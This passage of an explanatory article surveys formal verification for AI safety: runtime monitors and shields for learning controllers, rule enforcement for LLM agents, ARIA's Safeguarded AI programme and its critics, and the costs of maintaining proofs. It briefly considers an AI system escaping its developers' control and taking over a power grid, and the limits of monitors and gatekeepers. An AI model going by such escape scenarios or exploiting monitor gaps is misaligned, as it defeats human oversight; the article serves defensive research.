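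A more cautious design would hand control to a trusted backup. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that such a system needs a backup and a condition for switching to it, "not simply an alarm". In the wet-road example, the obvious backup is full braking, which the car is already doing, so the system would have to switch while braking could still work.

### Keeping several models

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) acknowledge that their earlier method gives no guarantee when the model is wrong. Their new method starts with several models, each with its own proof, and permits only actions that are safe according to all of them. It discards any model that an observation contradicts.

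With one model for a dry road and one for a wet road, the car in the example would at first need 101.7 m of clear road to accelerate. A short brake test could then rule out the wet model and reduce the requirement to 69.4 m. The controller can run such tests deliberately, provided they are safe under every remaining model.

In a cruise-control simulation with an unknown error in the car's acceleration, the new method had no crashes, while the 2018 method had 204 in 1,000 training episodes. But the guarantee requires one of the initial models to be correct. If it starts to rain after the car has discarded the model for wet roads, no correct model remains. Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of models when the car begins a new subtask, but this would help only if the rain began then.

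The 2019 paper also automates part of the maintenance. One of its procedures adds a disturbance to the equations and makes the matching changes to the rule and the proof script, so engineers do not have to restart the proof.

### Learning the missing numbers

Feng and colleagues replace the list of models with a single model that contains unknown quantities. The monitor starts with cautious bounds on these quantities and tightens them as measurements arrive. They prove that tightening the bounds can never turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

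For example, suppose engineers know only that the brakes achieve at least 3 m/s², and each measurement of the braking rate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². To limit the chance of a wrong bound to one in a million, the method subtracts 4.75 standard deviations from the measured rate. A single measurement of 4.8 m/s² then gives a bound of only 2.4 m/s², which is weaker than the original 3 m/s². If 100 independent measurements average 4.8 m/s², the standard deviation of the average is ten times smaller, and the bound rises to about 4.56 m/s². This reduces the required distance from 101.7 m to about 74 m.

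Each such calculation uses part of a fixed budget for the total probability of failure. The controller can learn when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must decide without seeing their values. Otherwise it could select the most favourable measurements, and the bound would be unreliable. For the same reason, it cannot reuse a measurement at a later step.

The table shows the average reward after training in simulations, with three runs for each entry. The last column gives the average number of crashes during training without a monitor. There were no crashes during training with either kind of monitor.

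| Task | No monitor | Fixed bounds | Learned bounds | Crashes without a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on smoother tracks, noisier sensors | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

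The difference between the second and third columns shows how much reward a controller can lose when its monitor blocks too many safe actions. In the bridge task, the robot may cross a river only where it has located the bridge, so with fixed bounds it never learned to cross.

Writing these monitors takes expertise. The four case studies required 32 proofs, of which 27 were automatic or needed only trivial help. An experienced user could complete each of the other five in under an hour.

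The simulations were designed to fit the models, so the absence of crashes does not test the main assumption. Feng and colleagues assume a "compatible environment", in which the equations, the noise and any fixed limits are as the engineers described them. For example, the model allows a track's slope to vary with position but not over time.

Other researchers learn more of the model from data, which replaces some assumptions with others. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a statistical method that estimates the physics and the uncertainty in that estimate. Its safety theorem assumes, among other things, that these uncertainty estimates are reliable. Feng and colleagues object that the assumptions behind such methods are almost impossible to check by experiment.

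### Shielding

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, derive a monitor automatically from a property in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. They call this monitor a shield. One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. When the inflow valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres enter per second, and between 0 and 1 litre always flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Half of this last requirement is

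G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

where G means "always" and X means "at the next step". In words, whenever the valve changes from open to closed, it stays closed for two more steps.

An algorithm then treats control of the tank as a game in which, at each step, an opponent chooses the flows within the stated limits and the shield chooses a valve setting. The algorithm identifies every state from which the opponent could force a violation, however many steps ahead, and the shield blocks any action that might lead to such a state. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. At 94, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would fill the tank to 100.

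The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the description could then cause a violation. Like the braking rule, it is complete relative to its model. Their experiments also included grid worlds, a simulated car and an Atari game. Across the experiments, the shielded learners never broke the rules and often learned faster.

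A shield can either offer the learner a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the learner has chosen it. In the second case, the learner may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always corrects them. The shield must then stay in place after training.

The main practical difference from Fulton and Platzer's method is that a computer constructs the shield without human help, whereas their method usually needs a person to find the rule and guide the proof. However, constructing the shield requires a description with finitely many states, and the number of states grows quickly as engineers add detail. Fulton and Platzer instead use differential equations, which describe continuous motion directly.

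Both depend on a correct model. The shield's algorithm counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the shield, so the shield does nothing to prepare for a leaking tank. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach and argue that it is unavoidable.

More recent shields relax this requirement only partly. As the system runs, the method in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns how likely each outcome is and updates the shield. Engineers must still supply the full list of states and the possible transitions between them. The shield guarantees only a limit on the probability of harm, because shields that rule out every violation are often too restrictive.

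### Systems without a good enough model

Trains, water tanks and aircraft suit these methods because engineers understand their physics and can measure the few quantities that matter. A self-driving car's braking is equally well understood, but its monitor also needs the obstacle's position. If a camera system misses a pedestrian, the monitor gets the clear distance wrong even though its calculation is correct. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) notes that monitors for such systems usually depend on machine learning to perceive the world, so part of the problem moves into the monitor. Verifying the perception network does not easily solve this because, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), simple changes to an image often cannot represent real shifts such as a change in the weather.

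Other people are also hard to model. If the monitor assumes that nearby drivers may do anything physically possible, the car can hardly move in traffic, but if it assumes that they obey the rules, its guarantee ends when one of them breaks them. In the aircraft case above, Feng and colleagues treat the other pilot as hostile until evidence shows that the aircraft is following the standard avoidance procedure. This works because there are only two possibilities to distinguish.

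Monitors for agents that act through language and software tools usually check the actions themselves against rules, because these agents have no equivalent of the braking equation. No known formula predicts what a reader will do after receiving an email, or everything a command will change on an unfamiliar server. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which translates a developer's rules into logic and enforces them while the language model writes its output. It achieved 100% compliance on several benchmarks.

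A rule of this kind might require an agent to check a customer's identity before issuing a refund. The monitor needs only a record of the agent's tool calls, so the guarantee can be strong, and like the braking rule, it still holds after the agent is retrained. But it covers only the order of the calls, so the agent could check the customer's identity and then refund the wrong amount.

Rules about the content of a conversation are harder to enforce. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, describes TemporalGuard, a tool that converts each message into simple true-or-false statements and checks temporal rules over the whole conversation. The logical check is exact, but its result is only as reliable as the conversion.

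A software agent may also lack a safe fallback. A train can always brake, and the proof depends on this. An agent that has moved half the records from one database to another may cause harm by continuing, stopping or trying to reverse its work. Without a model of the system, a monitor has no basis for choosing among these options.

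## Where to spend verification effort

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes building a kind of model that is missing from monitors for software agents, and basing guarantees about powerful AI on that model. The proposal has received public funding in Britain and has been sharply criticized. The dispute matters to anyone with a limited budget for proofs, because it is largely about which parts of a system a proof can usefully cover.

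### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces evidence, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI system sets the power reserve for an electricity grid, and the specification allows at most a 1% probability of a shortage within a year. In the world model, the probability that demand exceeds the forecast by more than 10% in any given hour is between 0.5 and 1 in a million. The engineers cannot narrow this range, so the verifier assumes the worst case, 1 in a million. If the system always keeps a 10% reserve, a shortage requires at least one such surge. A year has 8,760 hours, so the probability of a shortage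 is at most 8,760 in a million, or about 0.88%, which meets the specification.

This grid model does not meet one of Dalrymple and colleagues' conditions, because it leaves out generator failures. They require the world model to include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate the range of possibilities. The world model does not have to be complete, so the grid model can leave out what people do with their electricity, for example, as long as its limits on demand are right.

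The definition allows several levels of assurance. The strongest is a proof that the system never violates the specification in the model, as for the water tank that must not overflow. A sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, as for the grid, is weaker. An asymptotic guarantee holds only in the limit, for example as the amount of computation grows, so it may establish nothing about the amount an engineer has available. The verifier may also use a set of world models, which helps if nobody knows which is correct.

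### How ARIA's programme changed course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. In early 2024, ARIA planned to use frontier AI in areas such as energy and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees. It hoped that success would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's outputs before they take effect.

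ARIA offered funding for theory, applications and machine learning. It lists 22 theory projects, which are to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and proof certificates. In its call for these projects, ARIA also asked for a form of version control, so that people can update a model or a proof in small steps. In April 2025, nine teams received funding for applications (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). For machine learning, ARIA (2025) offered a grant of £18 million to one organisation.

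ARIA cancelled that grant in late 2025 and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, gives two reasons in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026. Frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA also dropped the next round of physical applications because, it said, events had falsified its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper gives little protection if people can use an equally capable model without one.

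Cybersecurity became the first priority. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA's case for the new funding, puts it at £20 million. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists awards of £2.5–3.5 million for each team that builds verified software and £2–3 million for a team that attacks it, so the money would cover about five to seven building teams. The builders work in eight-week cycles, and the attackers test each verified system. In early December 2026 ARIA had not announced the full list of winners but was already inviting further proposals.

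The results ARIA has described so far are mostly preparatory. A team working on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library and mathematical models of the processes, and identified promising uses for AI. It is now working with companies to build and test systems. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann expects its most important applications to come later, from others using its tools.

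### Proofs about models and claims about the world

Andrew Dickson criticises the whole approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He also responds to Tegmark and Omohundro, who argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that building AI to provably satisfy human requirements is the only path to controlled artificial general intelligence. They expect AI itself to make this feasible soon.

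Dickson first objects that proofs apply to symbols and rules, whereas the harm people fear happens in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof covered faults in the code, but not a broken transistor or the descent through the atmosphere. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. Eliminating the software risk would reduce a 50% failure rate only to about 40%.

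In the grid example, suppose a heatwave raises the chance of a surge to 2 in a million per hour. The upper limit on the probability of a yearly shortage then rises to 1.75%. The guarantee no longer holds for the real grid because one of the proof's assumptions has become false, even though the proof contains no mistake.

Dalrymple and colleagues concede this point in their definition, which requires only that the system satisfy the specification "with respect to the world model". They propose making the model cautious. Ammann adds that a monitor should compare incoming observations with the model and report anything that doesn't fit. Both measures help, but the proof still applies only to the model. The car on the wet road had such a monitor, which detected the weak brakes too late to prevent the crash.

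Dickson also objects to the word "guarantee". Engineers who estimate how likely a bridge is to fail do not claim to have proved that it will stand, and a DNA synthesiser that makes a dangerous pathogen only 1% of the time is not reassuring. The proponents' definition allows probabilities, so it does not require a failure rate of zero, but the limit on that rate has to be low enough to be useful. If a machine makes 1,000 sequences and each has a 1% chance of being dangerous, at least one dangerous sequence is almost certain. With a limit of one in a billion per sequence, the chance that any of the 1,000 is dangerous is at most one in a million.

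The two sides agree more than the essay's tone suggests. Dickson expects verification to keep improving the safety of cars and drones, partly through proofs about approximate models that run on board, and recommends verifying the code of powerful AI systems. But Dickson rejects the claim that such proofs will give strong guarantees against the most serious threats.

### Where no adequate model exists

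The second objection concerns biology and society. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating the virus in a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated one very simple cell, with two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of simulated time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Accurate starting data are also hard to get. When scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at the same level of detail would need about a million times as much.

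For a chatbot, it is unclear what to model, because people may post its replies on social media, put them in a political speech or send them to a stranger. Misinformation is also hard to define precisely, because even a true statement or a real photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

The best reply to Dickson's objection is to prove something narrower, such as that a synthesiser refuses every sequence that closely matches an entry on a list of known pathogens. This is a property of strings of letters, so proving it does not require simulating a body. The proof would depend on the machine's design and on the list, and a new pathogen that resembles nothing on the list would get through. The reply therefore meets the objection for a stated list of dangers, but not for "harm" in general.

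Omohundro takes a similar approach to security. Engineers would describe a class of attackers and design the system so that no attacker in that class can break a stated rule, such as keeping a cryptographic key secret. They wouldn't need to model the attacker's mind, because the proof covers everything the attacker can do. This works best for digital systems, whose rules people have written down. A proof that no message can persuade a bank clerk to reveal a password would need a model of the clerk.

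Dickson and Omohundro also disagree about how much AI can help. In a reply to Dickson's essay, Omohundro reports that several experts expected language models to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. The experts were right, and agents now write proofs for whole operating system kernels. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, and doubted that it would help with models and specifications before superintelligence arrived, by which time it would be too late.

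That doubt is harder to assess. Dickson argues that experts have already spent millions of hours on such models, so adding more expert-level workers may not be enough. AI agents are much faster than human experts, and thousands can work at once. This weakens the argument where the obstacle is labour, but less so where it is missing measurements. The supply-chain team had to ask people how their processes worked, because much of that knowledge was not written down in a usable form.

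### Whether the proof describes this machine

The third objection is about upkeep. Even if a proof about a DNA synthesiser is correct, a buyer must still know that the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof, with the same circuits, no manufacturing defects and no hidden backdoor. Parts wear out and technicians replace them, so one inspection is not enough. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems will need intensive, continuous inspection, and doubts that AI companies would agree to it. Someone using a chatbot over the internet is in a worse position because they cannot tell which model is answering.

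The proponents have not yet answered this objection. Ammann lists it as an open problem. She notes that someone who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question. She points to cryptographic methods such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing the private data behind it.

A company could publish a code computed from its chatbot's weights, called a commitment, and attach to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that proving every inference or training step requires a lot of computation. One proposal is to make the commitments during training and produce the proofs afterwards. The paper also lists as an open question how to keep calculations identical to the last bit on different hardware.

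Such a proof would meet the chatbot version of Dickson's objection, because a user could tell which weights produced the answer, but it would not show that the answer was harmless.

### What specialists consider promising

*Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of AI safety research for importance and tractability, each out of 5. The two ratings were multiplied to give a "promise" score out of 25. Forecasting AI capabilities ranked first, and six of the top ten areas involved better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. In general, the specialists preferred practical evaluation and monitoring to theoretical work.

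This ranking is weak evidence about verification in late 2026. The respondents were specialists in AI safety, not in formal methods, and they answered before agents could write large proofs. Better tools could also change the ranking, because each score is importance multiplied by tractability. An area rated 5 for importance and 2 for tractability scores 10, below an area rated 4 and 3, which scores 12. If better tools raise the first area's tractability to 4, its score doubles to 20.

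Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, interviewed 30 practitioners from industry and academia about what helps and hinders the verification of real programs. They identified proof maintenance as one of the obstacles that earlier research had underexplored. Thirty interviews can show that this problem exists, but not how common it is.

A speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls verification an important part of a portfolio but warns against over-claiming. This leaves open which proofs belong in the portfolio.

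### Six possible targets

The candidates differ in what a proof about them can establish and in how often engineers have to repeat the work.

| Target | What a proof can establish | What makes new work necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | One trained network has a stated property | Each retraining |
| Training program | The program carries out the intended algorithm | Edits to the program or its libraries |
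| Surrounding software | For example, one user's data never reach another user | Edits to the software |
| Monitor | The permitted actions are safe, if the model is correct | Changes to the physical system or its model |
| Proof checker | The checker accepts only valid proofs | Changes to the checker, which are rare |
| Specification | It is consistent, or implies a simpler requirement | Changes in what people want |

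**Learned weights.** A proof about the weights comes closest to the behaviour people care about, but verifiers can handle only fairly small networks or simple properties. Ammann sees promise in neural certificates, which are easier to check than to find. Suppose a controller keeps a room at a set temperature, and x is the deviation from it. If the controller halves x every minute, x² falls to a quarter of its previous value each time, which proves that the temperature approaches the target. For a complicated system, nobody can write down a suitable formula, so researchers train a second network to compute a number that plays the role of x². A verifier must then confirm that this number falls from every state in the region.

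After retraining the controller, engineers could first check whether the old certificate still works, but this check involves two networks, so the usual limits on network size apply.

A proof about the training program remains valid after every retraining, because retraining changes the weights and not the program. It could show, for example, that the program computes each update correctly. But a correct program that trains on wrongly labelled pictures will learn the wrong labels. A cryptographic proof that a particular training run followed the program has the same limitation, since it covers how the weights were produced and not what the network does.

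Most of the new money is going to the software around the model. ARIA is funding Keystone, a project involving Imperial College London and EPFL, to build verified software for serving language models to many users. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes how an attacker could make the service unavailable, and how one customer's queries could leak to another on the same graphics card. Proofs that rule out these failures don't depend on what the language model has learned, so they still hold for a new model unless it requires changes to the software.

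Verified software has also withstood real attacks. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, held up against sustained attacks on real vehicles, one of them a manned helicopter. The proofs covered only parts of the helicopter, including some that the attackers needed to break.

Other projects have chosen small pieces of critical code. Galois and Math, Inc. set out to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel that establish encrypted connections. Galois' *High Voltage* describes the project as a test of whether the method works on deployed code. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes running AI models in facilities that have few features and fixed software, and that use formal methods for the most critical components. Fixed software makes such a facility less useful for general purposes,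 but it means the proofs rarely need repair.

*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* gives a reason to harden software further than ordinary security would justify. If an AI system escaped its developers' control, a power grid with hardened software might be more difficult for it to take over. This approach doesn't require a proof about the AI system, but defenders would have to find and protect the systems that matter before an attacker reaches them.

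A monitor is worth verifying where engineers have a reliable model and a safe action to fall back on. Verifying a proof checker is useful in every project, because an error in it could undermine any proof that relies on it. ARIA writes in the calls for Keystone and similar projects that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This is true only if the checker is sound and people have reviewed the statements it checks.

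Ammann's plans would also use the checker in maintenance. AI agents would store programs, specifications and proofs in a shared database, which would accept a theorem only with a valid proof. After a change, the database would recheck only what the change affects. If 50 of 10,000 theorems depend on an edited function, the other 9,950 would need no attention.

**The specification.** The CertiGC and xv6 projects each had, for a time, a valid proof of a specification that was too weak. Formal methods can find some faults in a specification by comparing it with a simpler requirement. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reports that verification helped find an attack on a draft of TLS 1.3, the standard that protects most web traffic. The draft would have let an attacker impersonate a client. The fault was in the design, so even a program that implemented the draft correctly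 would have had it.

Other choices depend on how much risk people will accept. Ammann suggests specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. If a grid already has a 2% chance of a shortage each year, one could require an AI controller not to raise that chance, or to halve it. A proof can show that a controller meets either requirement, but the people who depend on the grid have to decide which one to set. Ammann's programme therefore also funds research on how groups with different attitudes to risk can agree on a specification.

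### What a proof costs over three years

Suppose a company operates delivery robots. A monitor makes each robot brake in time for obstacles, and its proof takes 200 hours of work. The company changes the robots' brakes or motors twice a year, and each change requires 10 hours of work on the proof. It also retrains the camera network 50 times a year, and checking the local robustness of each new version takes 10 hours. Over three years, the costs are

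monitor: 200 + 3 × 2 × 10 = 260 hours

network: 3 × 50 × 10 = 1,500 hours

The monitor takes more work at first, but the totals are equal after about five months. The result depends mainly on how often each part changes. If the company retrained the network only twice a year, the checks would take 60 hours over three years, which is less than the monitor would take.

It also matters how many of these hours are human work. If a computer does nearly all the checking and an engineer spends half an hour reading each result, the 150 checks take 75 hours of human work. AI agents can also reduce the human work on the monitor, but someone still has to decide whether the equations describe the new brakes.

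Even accurate cost figures would not be enough to choose between verifying the monitor and verifying the network, because the two proofs establish different things. The monitor's proof shows that a robot stops in time if it knows the distance to the obstacle. The network's proof shows that small changes to certain pictures do not alter their classification. The monitor's proof does not help if the monitor receives the wrong distance because the camera missed a child, and the network's proof does not help if the camera sees the child but the robot is driving too fast to stop.

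The company therefore needs to know how its robots are likely to fail. Suppose it expects 20 collisions in three years, 12 because a robot brakes too late for an obstacle it has detected and 8 because the camera misses the obstacle. The monitor could prevent the first 12, and would take about 22 hours for each one prevented. The robustness checks would take 1,500 hours and might prevent only one of the other 8, because most missed obstacles involve darkness, rain or unusual objects rather than tiny changes to a familiar picture. The company would probably do better to buy a radar that measures distance without the camera network, so that the monitor could act on some obstacles the camera misses.
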